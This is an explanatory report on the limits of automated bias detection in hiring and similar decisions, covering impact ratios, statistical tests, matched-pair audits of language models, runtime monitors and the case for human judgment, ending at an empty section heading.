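# The limits of automated bias detection in autonomous systems, and the role of human judgment in correcting them

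## Disparity, bias and correction: the ideas needed

Automated bias detection uses software to test whether a decision-making system treats groups of people differently. Employers, lenders and public agencies increasingly rely on such systems to rank job applicants, score loan requests or sort benefit claims, often in numbers too large for staff to check individually. A bias test, called a detector, produces a measurement. People disagree about what should happen next, particularly about whether a person has to decide.

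In a hypothetical case, an employer advertises one job and receives 2,000 applications. A screening system scores them and sends out the rejections before anyone has opened an application. A detector then reports that the system recommended 600 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 450 of the 1,000 in group B. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favorable decision, so the rates are 60% and 45%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.75, which means group B is recommended at three quarters of group A's rate.

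The numbers in the preceding example are invented, but the situation is ordinary. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications screened by pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. Each position drew 2,404 applications on average, and employers typically rejected the people whom the software did not recommend. In a lawsuit against the software company Workday, Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for a customer service job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on this detail when it let part of his case go forward (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2024). Workday told the court that 1.1 billion applications were rejected over the period in dispute, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches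 Next Stage* (2025).

That morning, the employer knows the two rates, and with groups this large it can all but rule out chance. It does not know whether the rejected applicants could have done the job, which part of the assessment produced the gap, or whether the gap is unfair. Under the four-fifths rule, in guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look closer. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) describes this as a general guideline and adds that an employer can meet it and still have an unlawful procedure. The guideline may also be withdrawn. The EEOC planned to rescind its part of the underlying rules, with a projected effective date of January 2027 according to the National Law Review, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

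### Autonomous systems and the people around them

An autonomous system is one whose decisions take effect without a person reviewing each one. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, so a recruiter would have had to sign off on all 950 rejections. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system run and can step in but does not approve each decision, like a recruiter with a live count of the night's rejections and a way to halt them. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, add a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews totals afterwards, roughly as the reader of the morning's report does. The terms are used loosely, and Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, in *Humans in the loop*, apply "human in the loop" to any design that builds in human oversight, intervention or collaboration.

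A system can still count as autonomous when a person signs off on its decisions. European data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), repeats the official guidance that a company cannot escape the restriction by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as automated.

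Workday and its opponents disagree about whether people made the decisions to reject applicants, which depends on whether anyone opened the files. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company described itself in November 2026 filings as a vendor that made none of the challenged decisions, since recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject. Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, points to rejections that arrived within hours or outside business hours as a sign that nobody had read her applications, KEYT reported. The court has made no finding, and the timing of an email is only indirect evidence.

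### Disparity, bias, discrimination

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in decisions or errors, whatever its cause and whether or not it is wrong. Bias is a systematic influence of group membership, or of a proxy for it, that makes treatment worse than it should be. Discrimination is treatment or effects that the law forbids. The law covers characteristics such as race, sex and age, and people who share one of these form a protected group. Disparity, bias and discrimination usually occur together, so people often use the words interchangeably, but each can occur without the others.

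A trucking company rejects every applicant who lacks the license legally required to drive its trucks. A smaller share of female applicants than male applicants have the license, so women have a lower selection rate, which is a disparity. Whatever the reasons for that difference, the screen is neither biased nor discriminatory, because it reads the license correctly for everyone and the company cannot lawfully give the job to someone without it.

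Suppose an assessment game measures reaction time, and applicants with old phones lose points because the screen lags. These applicants are slightly stronger on everything else, so they pass as often as other people, and old phones are equally common in every protected group. A detector that compares pass rates finds no disparity, and no statute protects the owners of old phones. The game is still biased against them, because each received a lower score than they had earned.

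Discrimination without bias or disparity is an unusual case. If a test underrates one racial group by five points and an employer adds the five points back, scores match ability and selection rates are equal. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 nevertheless forbids employers to adjust employment test scores by race, so a well-meant correction can be unlawful. Employers also have less room for such corrections than they once did. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that they can no longer defend themselves by citing 1979 guidelines on when they could take race or sex into account in response to an adverse impact.

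American legal procedure separates disparity from discrimination. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, in the University of Miami Law Review, sets out the order of proof for disparate impact, the doctrine covering practices that look neutral but fall harder on a protected group. The plaintiff first identifies a specific practice with a statistically significant impact. The employer may then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by naming an alternative that would serve the employer as well without the impact, and that the employer refused to adopt. The plaintiff need not prove intent; the judge in Mobley's case dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but kept the disparate impact claims. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, reduces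 the matter to whether the screen measures what the job requires, which an impact ratio cannot show.

### The table of right and wrong predictions

A screening system makes predictions, in this case about who would do the job well. Crossing the prediction with the truth gives four cells. For group A they might be:

| Group A | Would do the job well | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 480 | 120 | 600 |
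| Rejected | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

These cells give four rates. The selection rate is the share of the group that the system recommended, 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. The base rate is the share of the group that truly has the property being predicted, which here is also 60%, by coincidence. The false positive rate is the share of people who would not do the job well whom the system recommended anyway, 120 out of 400, or 30%. Precision is the share of recommended people who would do the job well, 480 out of 600, or 80%.

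Whether a false positive hurts anyone depends on how the prediction is used. In hiring, it benefits an applicant wrongly judged to be suitable, but when a welfare agency predicts fraud, it puts an honest claimant under investigation.

For group B the detector supplied one number, 450 recommendations. At least two quite different tables fit it.

| | Group A | Group B, equal error | Group B, unequal error |
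|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, would do well | 480 | 360 | 360 |
| Recommended, would not | 120 | 90 | 90 |
| Rejected, would do well | 120 | 90 | 240 |
| Rejected, would not | 280 | 460 | 310 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Base rate | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 16.4% | 22.5% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of suitable people rejected | 20% | 20% | 40% |

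In the middle column, the system rejects a fifth of the suitable people in each group, and the selection gap comes from a difference in base rates. In the last column, the groups are equally suitable, but the system rejects suitable members of group B twice as often as those of group A. The impact ratio is 0.75 in both cases. The employer can't tell the cases apart by observing its hires for longer, because the two versions of group B are identical among the applicants it interviews and differ only among those it rejects, whose work it never sees. It would have to hire some of the rejected applicants or find evidence elsewhere.

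### Four steps from a number to a remedy

People who talk about "removing bias" tend to conflate four tasks. The first is detecting a disparity, which requires outcomes, group labels and arithmetic. The second is finding its cause, such as a timed game, a gap in the training data, or a real difference in licenses held. The third is judging whether the disparity is wrong by comparing its cause with a standard, such as what the job requires. A timed game may be defensible for an air traffic controller and hard to defend for a payroll clerk, even if it produces the same disparity for both jobs. The fourth is choosing a response, or corrective action, which can range from reopening one application to withdrawing the system.

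An audit can detect a disparity without identifying its cause. In a loan-servicing log simulated by Darapaneni and colleagues, an AI agent proposed adverse action on 36.9% of the accounts it had guessed to be women's and 31.2% of those it had guessed to be men's. They call that raw gap "uninformative on its own" because the groups may differ in credit risk. Comparing accounts of similar risk left a gap of 6.0 percentage points. They could attribute this gap to the guess about sex because they had built that effect into the simulation, whereas an auditor of a live system could not be sure of the cause.

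The choice of response matters too. If the employer can interview only 1,050 people, equal selection rates mean 525 from each group, and 75 members of group A lose an interview to 75 members of group B. If it can interview more, it might raise group B's rate to 60% by recommending another 150 people. Under the "equal error" table, only 90 of group B's rejected applicants are suitable, so at least 60 of the 150 would be poor choices even if the employer picked perfectly. Under the "unequal error" table, 240 are suitable. The same correction would therefore mostly reverse mistaken rejections under the "unequal error" table, while under the "equal error" table part of it would not correct any mistake.

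### The argument for human judgment

The case for putting a person between the detector and the correction can be set out in five premises.

1. Detectors see only part of the disparities. Across all pymetrics applications, Bommasani and colleagues found selection rates of 52.5% for Black and 58.3% for White applicants, a ratio of about 0.90, which raises no alarm. Taking positions one at a time, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.62% of them. About 60% of applicants had given no race at all.
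2. Fairness measures conflict when base rates differ, so choosing one is a choice about whom to protect.
3. A disparity shows neither its cause nor its wrongness.
4. Every correction moves burdens between people.
5. Such choices need someone who has the authority to make them and who must answer for them.

The first four premises support only the conclusion that measurement leaves a choice open, and they would hold even if software made that choice. The fifth premise, the one critics attack, is needed to conclude that a person must make it. In its favor, CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, argues that automated systems are inadequate for decisions that involve ethical concerns, social context and long-term consequences as well as likelihoods. The court in Mobley's case added a legal reason, that employers cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating hiring to a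 third party. In practice, the answerable person can be hard to identify. Workday says that two companies built the three features at issue and that each customer turns them on and configures them.

The five premises don't require a human in the loop for every decision. A board that picks the fairness measure, or an officer who can suspend the system after a bad report, would satisfy the fifth premise, arguably better than a recruiter who clicks "approve" 950 times.

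### Two rival views

Some people would accept nearly all of this and still keep human judgment out of daily operation. They would have people debate the measure, the threshold and the response once, openly and in advance, and then have a machine apply the result to everyone. The appeal is speed and consistency. Bommasani and colleagues consider it infeasible for people to review thousands of applications per position by hand. The pymetrics models also give the same output for the same input, so the researchers could run every applicant through every model and see what would have happened elsewhere, which nobody can do with recruiters. Crootof and colleagues, quoted in EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), warn of hybrid systems in which "human slowness roadblocks algorithmic speed" and human bias undermines consistency. But they don't advocate pure automation, and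 in the same passage they warn that algorithmic speed and inflexibility can spoil human decisions.

A consistent system repeats its mistakes. Among people who applied to ten pymetrics positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, more than chance would produce. The argument for consistency depends on whether the people who write a rule can foresee the cases it will apply to, and on how quickly they revise it when they have not.

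The second rival view is that a human reviewer who does not check a machine's advice properly is worse than useless, because the organization can call the decision human and the people affected believe that somebody checked. EDPS, the European Union's data protection supervisor, holds that simply adding a person does not ensure better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability. When police in Durham, England, introduced a risk-scoring tool in 2017, they kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. One explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking. Another is workload. In a loan-servicing example from Darapaneni and colleagues, a human reviews some three hundred proposals a day, which allows about 96 seconds each in an eight-hour shift.

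EDPS takes this as a reason to improve reviewers rather than remove them. Its checklist (EDPS, 2026) ties the effectiveness of oversight to its design and calls for more formal and robust arrangements where the risk to people is high. The case of Ofqual, Britain's exam regulator, illustrates the critics' concern. In 2020 its grading algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the external advisory group that Ofqual had set up had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. This doesn't refute the fifth premise, which requires overseers to have authority, but it is a fair warning that institutions may readily appoint overseers who have none.

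## How automated bias detectors work

Every bias detector makes a comparison. It may compare the decisions that real applicants in two groups received, or the decisions on two invented applicants who differ only in name. The comparisons an auditor can make depend mostly on access. An employer has its own hiring records, while an outside researcher may have only a paid connection to the model.

| Detector | Data it needs | Question it answers |
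|---|---|---|
| Group test on decisions | Past decisions and each person's group | Does one group get the favorable decision less often than chance would explain? |
| Group test on errors | The same, plus the truth about each person | Does the system make more mistakes about one group? |
| Matched-pair test | Permission to run invented cases through the system | Does the decision change when only a group signal changes? |
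| Query-saving audit | A pool of labeled cases and the system's scores for some of them | How large is the gap, to a chosen precision, for the fewest queries? |
| Runtime monitor | A live stream of decisions, with groups | How large is the gap so far, and how certain is that figure? |

### Group tests

The simplest detector needs two facts about each applicant, the decision and the group. It computes the selection rates and the impact ratio, and then checks whether chance could explain the gap. The usual check is the two-sample z-test:

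z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. The denominator is the typical gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate.

Suppose a system selects 500 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 150 of 400 in the other. The selection rates are 50% and 37.5%, and the impact ratio is 0.75. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 3 percentage points between groups of this size. The actual gap is 12.5 points, so z is about 4.2. If the underlying rates were equal, a gap this large would turn up about twice in 100,000 trials.

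If the second group has only 40 applicants and the system selects 15, the ratio is still 0.75, but z falls to about 1.55, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. Bommasani and colleagues use the conventional thresholds, a ratio below 0.8 for practical significance and a z of at least 1.96 for statistical significance. The gap meets the first threshold but not the second, so the test does not flag it. At the same selection rate, the test would still not flag the gap with 64 applicants in the smaller group (z is 1.94), but it would with 72 (z is 2.05).

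With large groups, even a small gap can produce a high z. If a system selects 50% of one group and 48% of another, with 10,000 in each, the ratio is 0.96 but z is about 2.8. Auditors report both because the ratio measures the size of the gap, while z measures how hard the gap is to explain by chance.

The four-fifths rule, as EEOC (2024) states it, has exceptions on both sides of the 0.8 threshold. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a recruiting drive has made the minority or female applicants unrepresentative of the usual pool. If the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at the same procedure used elsewhere. If an employer keeps no records, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data if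 the employer has too few members of the group in that job.

An auditor also has to decide what counts as one selection process. Under the EEOC text, the auditor normally looks at the whole process first and examines its parts only if the total shows adverse impact. For a vendor whose software serves many employers, Bommasani and colleagues argue for testing each position separately. With so many tests, some will exceed the 1.96 threshold by chance, so they also report results under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which uses a stricter threshold to keep the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions low.

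On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the federal guidelines behind the 0.8 threshold are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC's planned rescission would leave other agencies free to keep interpreting them for themselves, according to the National Law Review. The underlying calculation is also part of local law in New York City, where *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* bars employers from using an automated hiring tool more than a year after its last audit. The audit must at least calculate each category's selection rate and impact ratio.

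A group test on errors uses the same arithmetic on a narrower set of people. It might include only the applicants who would do the job well and compare the share of each group that the system rejected. This would distinguish the two versions of group B in the hiring example, but only if someone knew which rejected applicants would have done the job well.

### Matched-pair tests

Group tests on real applicants are hard to interpret because the applicants differ in more than their group. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested a language model, a program that reads and produces text, on real job candidates. The model gave its top rating to women more often than to men, and to Black and Hispanic applicants more often than to White ones, although the sample was too small for precise estimates. The results could not show whether the model was biased or those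 applicants were better qualified.

In a matched-pair test, an auditor copies an application, changes only the name or another group signal, runs both versions through the system and compares the results. Because the applications are otherwise identical, other differences between applicants can't explain a gap in the results. Economists developed the method to test human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with distinctively White names received about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

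DiscrimEval, a set of test questions from the AI company Anthropic, was an early large application of automated bias detection to language models. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to draft 96 decision questions on subjects from mortgages to parole, and kept 70 after reviewing them by hand. In each question, "yes" is the good outcome for the person. They then filled in the person's details with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 questions.

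Tamkin and colleagues then recorded the probability that the model Claude 2.0 gave to "yes" and converted it to log odds, so that effects could be added and compared. Their discrimination score is the difference in log odds between a given person and a white 60-year-old man. A score of +1 corresponds to a rise in the chance of "yes" from 50% to 73%. Claude 2.0 favored women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavored people over 60. When the prompts gave a name instead of stating race and gender, the effects were much smaller, and the one for Black subjects was no longer statistically significant. These figures are historical, since Claude 2.0 is several generations old, but researchers have since applied the same idea to résumés on a larger scale.

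Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and created four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Fourteen language models each answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for every candidate, for a total of 24,024 pairs per model. Only pairs in which the two answers differed affect the measured gap. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the White-named candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points.

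McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be due to chance. It subtracts one from the difference between the two counts, squares the result, and divides by the sum of the counts. Here that gives about 186, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. None of the thirteen later models significantly favored White names. Seven significantly favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points (Llama-3.1-8B), even after Gao and colleagues corrected for testing fourteen models. The researchers suggest that changes in how developers train models to behave caused the reversal. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and their sample includes only one older model.

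In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) changed several signals at once, whereas Gao and colleagues changed only names. They turned each of 2,484 anonymized résumés into twelve versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. All twelve kept the same work history, education and skills but differed in name and title, pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and descriptive wording such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models, told to act either as a regular recruiter or as a senior hiring expert, estimated a salary, listed suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

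Every model, in both roles, gave the male version a higher average salary estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Gao and colleagues found that most newer models favored women for phone interviews, but the two studies measured different outputs and changed different things, so their results don't conflict. To find out how much the wording mattered, Keita and colleagues reran 300 résumés with identical descriptions for both sexes. For the regular recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models. Where they could detect this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. An auditor who had only tested all these changes together might have attributed the whole gap to the name.

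Even a name alone conveys education, income and citizenship as well as race, as Keita and colleagues point out, and a title such as "Mrs." adds marital status. If a model gives a lower score to a profile with a distinctively Black name, it may be responding to race, to the social class the name suggests, or to both. Auditors reduce the problem by using many names. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 different full names per group, so that a few unusual names could not drive the result. They also asked four models to guess the group from the full profile. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, the Native American versions 48% of the time and the White versions only 8%, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.

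A matched-pair test shows that a signal changed the decision, but not which of the signal's associations caused the change. It also covers only the signals the auditor thought to change. Swapping names, for example, would not detect a model's response to dialect or to other traces of identity in the text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and other research that found traces of identity in the prose of résumés after personal details were removed.

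How the auditor asks the question also matters. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, using hiring, lending and emergency medicine profiles from the public benchmark AgentFairBench. The models rated candidates singly, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates side by side. When the four were identical except for their names, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular.

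Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by mixing strong and weak candidates, with each race appearing equally often at each level of quality and in each place in the list. They planned 36 comparisons across subjects, groups and formats, and none showed a significant difference after correction. Candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking, an effect at least comparable to any they found for race. They also found that one of their own checks, which used reworded instructions, had attached the two groups of names to different applications. Black names seemed to lose 0.32 points in that check, but the loss shrank to 0.01 when they compared matching applications.

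### Auditing a closed model with few queries

Outside auditors often have to pay for each query to a commercial model, and the provider may limit how many they can make. Random sampling wastes many of those queries on cases that barely change the estimate of the model's bias. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann et al., 2026) introduces Bounded Active Fairness Auditing (BAFA), which picks the cases that should narrow the estimate fastest.

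BAFA measures how well a system ranks people or texts. For a filter that scores comments for toxicity, the measure is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The auditor wants to know how far this figure differs between comments about two groups. The auditor needs a pool of cases with known groups and correct labels, and the audit then proceeds in rounds:

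1. BAFA sends a small, balanced sample of cases to the closed model and records the scores.
2. It trains two small stand-in models on the auditor's own computer. Both must reproduce the recorded scores to within a set tolerance, but the training pushes one toward the largest group gap that those scores allow and the other toward the smallest. The two gaps form the ends of an interval.
3. Both stand-ins score every case that BAFA has not yet sent. It sends the cases on which they differ most.
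4. It retrains the stand-ins with the new scores and repeats the process until the interval is narrow enough, then reports the midpoint.

The savings come from the third step. If one stand-in gives a comment 0.9 for toxicity and the other gives it 0.3, the real score must differ from at least one of them, and the interval will probably shrink. The auditor is less likely to learn anything from the real score when both stand-ins give the comment 0.5.

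In a test on online comments, BAFA needed an average of 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true gap, while sampling evenly across groups needed 5,956, about 41 times as many. This test favored BAFA because Hartmann and colleagues had deliberately built a large gap into the model. The second test used short biographies and GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model with a much smaller gap between men and women. BAFA needed 340 queries, while even sampling needed 1,748, about five times as many. With a looser target of 0.05, the difference shrank to 148 queries against 212.

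Those figures count the queries needed before the estimate came close to an answer the researchers already knew. A real auditor does not know the answer and has to rely on the width of the interval. The interval contained the true gap more than 95% of the time on the comments, but less often on the biographies, where the small stand-ins resembled the commercial model less closely. BAFA also uses more computing time to save queries, since it retrains its stand-ins in every round. Hartmann and colleagues concede that this is awkward for the poorly funded auditors they want to help.

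### Monitoring a live system

Unlike the tests described so far, which examine a system at one moment, a runtime monitor tracks the system while it works. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, describe monitors that need no archive of past cases because they store a running average and update it after every decision. If the system has selected 149 of 399 applicants in a group and then selects the next one, the monitor multiplies the old average by 399, adds 1 and divides by 400, which gives a new average of 37.5%.

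The average describes past decisions, but an auditor usually wants to know the underlying rate that produced them. The monitor therefore adds a margin of error, which shrinks as decisions accumulate. In the simplest case, with 95% confidence, the margin after t decisions is √[ln(40)/(2t)]. For the group test, this gives 50% plus or minus 4.3 points for the group of 1,000, and 37.5% plus or minus 6.8 points for the group of 400. The two ranges do not overlap, so the monitor can report a gap.

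That margin is valid for a single check at a time chosen in advance. Checking after every decision gives the range many chances to miss the true rate, and over an endless run it will almost certainly do so at least once. Cano and colleagues also give a wider margin that holds at all times simultaneously with 95% confidence. For the same two groups, it is 9.4 and 14.6 points. The ranges now overlap, so a monitor that checks after every decision would need more data before raising an alarm, even though the one-off z-test on the same decisions gave 4.2.

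Both margins assume that each group's underlying rate stays constant. That assumption fails if the company retrains the system or different people start applying. Cano and colleagues describe monitors for some changing systems. One kind works if the rate shifts by a known amount after each outcome. Another works for a system that moves between hidden states, provided that it keeps returning to all of them and the auditor can put an upper limit on how long it takes to settle into its long-run pattern.

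Suppose a system selects 90% of a group in one state and 10% in another, and rarely switches between them. In the long run it selects half, but a monitor that assumes a constant rate could observe one long stretch in the first state and report 90% with a narrow margin of error. Correcting for the switching multiplies that margin by three times the square root of the settling time. If the system takes 25 decisions to settle, the margin is 15 times as wide, and the monitor needs 225 times as many decisions to reach the same precision. With no assumptions at all, a monitor can report the past average exactly but can guarantee nothing about the long run, because no record of past decisions rules out a later change.

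Monitors of error rates also need the true outcome of each case. Cano and colleagues note that the textbook example of bank loans assumes the bank finds out whether every applicant would have repaid, including those it turned down. Their work also covers "shields", which go beyond detection by overwriting decisions to keep a measure within limits.

### Fairness toolkits

Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and AI Fairness 360, from IBM, are free software libraries that automate group tests, so most organizations do not need to write these calculations themselves. The user supplies the system's decisions, each person's group and, for error rates, the correct answers. The software calculates selection rates, false positive rates and many other measures for each group, and the differences and ratios between groups. Both libraries also include algorithms for reducing these gaps.

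The user still has to decide which groups to compare, whether to combine categories such as race and sex, and whether the "correct answers" are correct. If a manager's old ratings are used as the correct answers about who did the job well, the toolkit will count prejudiced ratings as correct. The impact ratio also depends on which group the user labels privileged and which unprivileged. AI Fairness 360 divides the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's, so swapping the labels in the worked example changes the ratio from 0.75 to 1.33.

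A toolkit can also report a dozen measures without indicating which one matters. In hiring, companies have often chosen a measure based on the law. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) examined vendors of hiring software and found that all those making concrete claims about removing bias referred to equal outcomes and the four-fifths rule. The law does not require employers to meet these standards if they can justify a disparity. The study suggests that vendors may have been catering to employers' fear of lawsuits.

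### Scale, consistency and repeatability

Despite these limits, detectors find disparities that no human reviewer could. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of the pairs that Gao and colleagues tested, and about a third of the split decisions favored the Black-named candidate. A recruiter reading those files one at a time would have had almost no chance of noticing the resulting two-point gap, and in real hiring would never see two applicants who differed only in name.

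Such an audit is also impractical to do by hand. Keita and colleagues designed theirs to use 1,490,400 requests. At one minute each, a person working full time would need about twelve years, and would recognize the candidate long before the twelfth version of the same résumé. A model treats each request as new, so the auditor can change one detail at a time, and anyone with the same files can repeat the audit after the next software update. The results may still differ between runs because some commercial models vary their answers to identical requests. Keita and colleagues measured this variation by sending some prompts more than once.

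Auditors can also test the detector. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in their medical rankings and checked whether their analysis found them. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48. It could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 places or less from zero, which gave them an estimate of how large a disparity their audit could miss.

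## What detectors miss and when they raise false alarms

A detector can calculate correctly and still mislead, because an auditor must first choose which decisions to combine and what to compare the result with. Poor choices can hide a disparity or create the appearance of one. Both problems bear on the first premise of the argument for human judgment, that detectors find only some disparities.

### Totals that hide adverse impact

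Suppose an employer uses the same screening software for warehouse jobs and finance jobs. Groups A and B each send 500 applications for each kind of job.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Finance | 150 of 500 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

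The totals match exactly, so an auditor who pools the jobs has no reason to look further. Yet the software selects group A at 60% of group B's rate in finance, and group B at about 70% of group A's rate in the warehouse. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) uses the same pair of jobs to explain what happened in the pymetrics data.

Researchers at pymetrics pooled the company's applications and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under the EEOC's standard. Bommasani and colleagues later got the same result when they pooled the applications to all 1,746 positions at 156 employers. They found an impact ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and no ratio below 0.8 for any group. They then tested each position separately because, under US guidance, adverse impact is assessed job by job.

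| Applicants | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

If none of the 772 positions had an underlying gap, about 39 would still cross the z-test's threshold by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction allows for this by ranking the tests by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value that falls below its own threshold, and flags that test and every test ranked ahead of it. On average, no more than 5% of the flagged tests should be false alarms.

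For Black applicants, the correction cut the number of positions from 136 to 82. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much legally, because the EEOC can choose to investigate a single employer.

Those 82 positions drew 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.9% of all their applications. The corresponding figure for Asian applicants was 14.7%. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most selected group in the affected positions, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

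The company had aimed to prevent this by removing bias from every model it produced. It trained each model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in its database. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. However, a check during development cannot guarantee the same result in use, because later applicants may differ from the people in the development data.

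Even pooling only similar jobs hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical occupations, the pooled ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, although 16.7% of the individual positions showed adverse impact after correction. Pooling did reveal adverse impact in architecture and engineering, where the ratio was 0.65, but only eight positions had enough data.

About 60% of the applications had no information on race, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may collect it. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess the missing entries and excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants of known race. This left more than half of the 1,746 positions untested for adverse impact on Black applicants. The researchers expect they undercounted the people and positions affected. It is harder to say whether the percentages would rise or fall with complete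 data, because people who report their race may differ from people who do not.

The data are also old, running from December 2018 to December 2022, and the models scored games rather than résumés. The data are strong evidence that pooling can hide adverse impact, but they can't show how common this is among the language models that employers use now. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not say whether an employer could justify the gaps.

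Gaps can also cancel out within a single job. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes models that favor a group on one feature and penalize it on another, so the group's selection rate looks normal. Ferrara proposes a test that first calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision. A second model then predicts the applicants' groups from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the features are contributing differently to the first model's decisions for different groups, even though the selection rates match.

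### Rejection by every employer

Testing each position separately can still miss people who are rejected everywhere they apply. Applicants could play the pymetrics games only once every 330 days, so every model that assessed them in that period used the same results. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if rejections were independent, roughly 3% of these people would be rejected from all four. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more exact baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rate of total rejection was higher than that baseline regardless of how many positions people applied to.

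They made the same comparison with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected by every company was about what independent decisions would produce. This suggests that the excess at pymetrics came from employers sharing a vendor, although the two datasets also differ in countries, job types and success rates.

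Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 models. Each applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them, so no one was rejected by every model. But because people do not apply everywhere, the researchers then limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones that had actually assessed that person. Under this limit, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

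An impact ratio would not reveal that every model rejects some of the same applicants, because those applicants need not share a race or sex. A single employer could not find this pattern either, since its records cover only its own applicants.

### A false alarm built into the arithmetic

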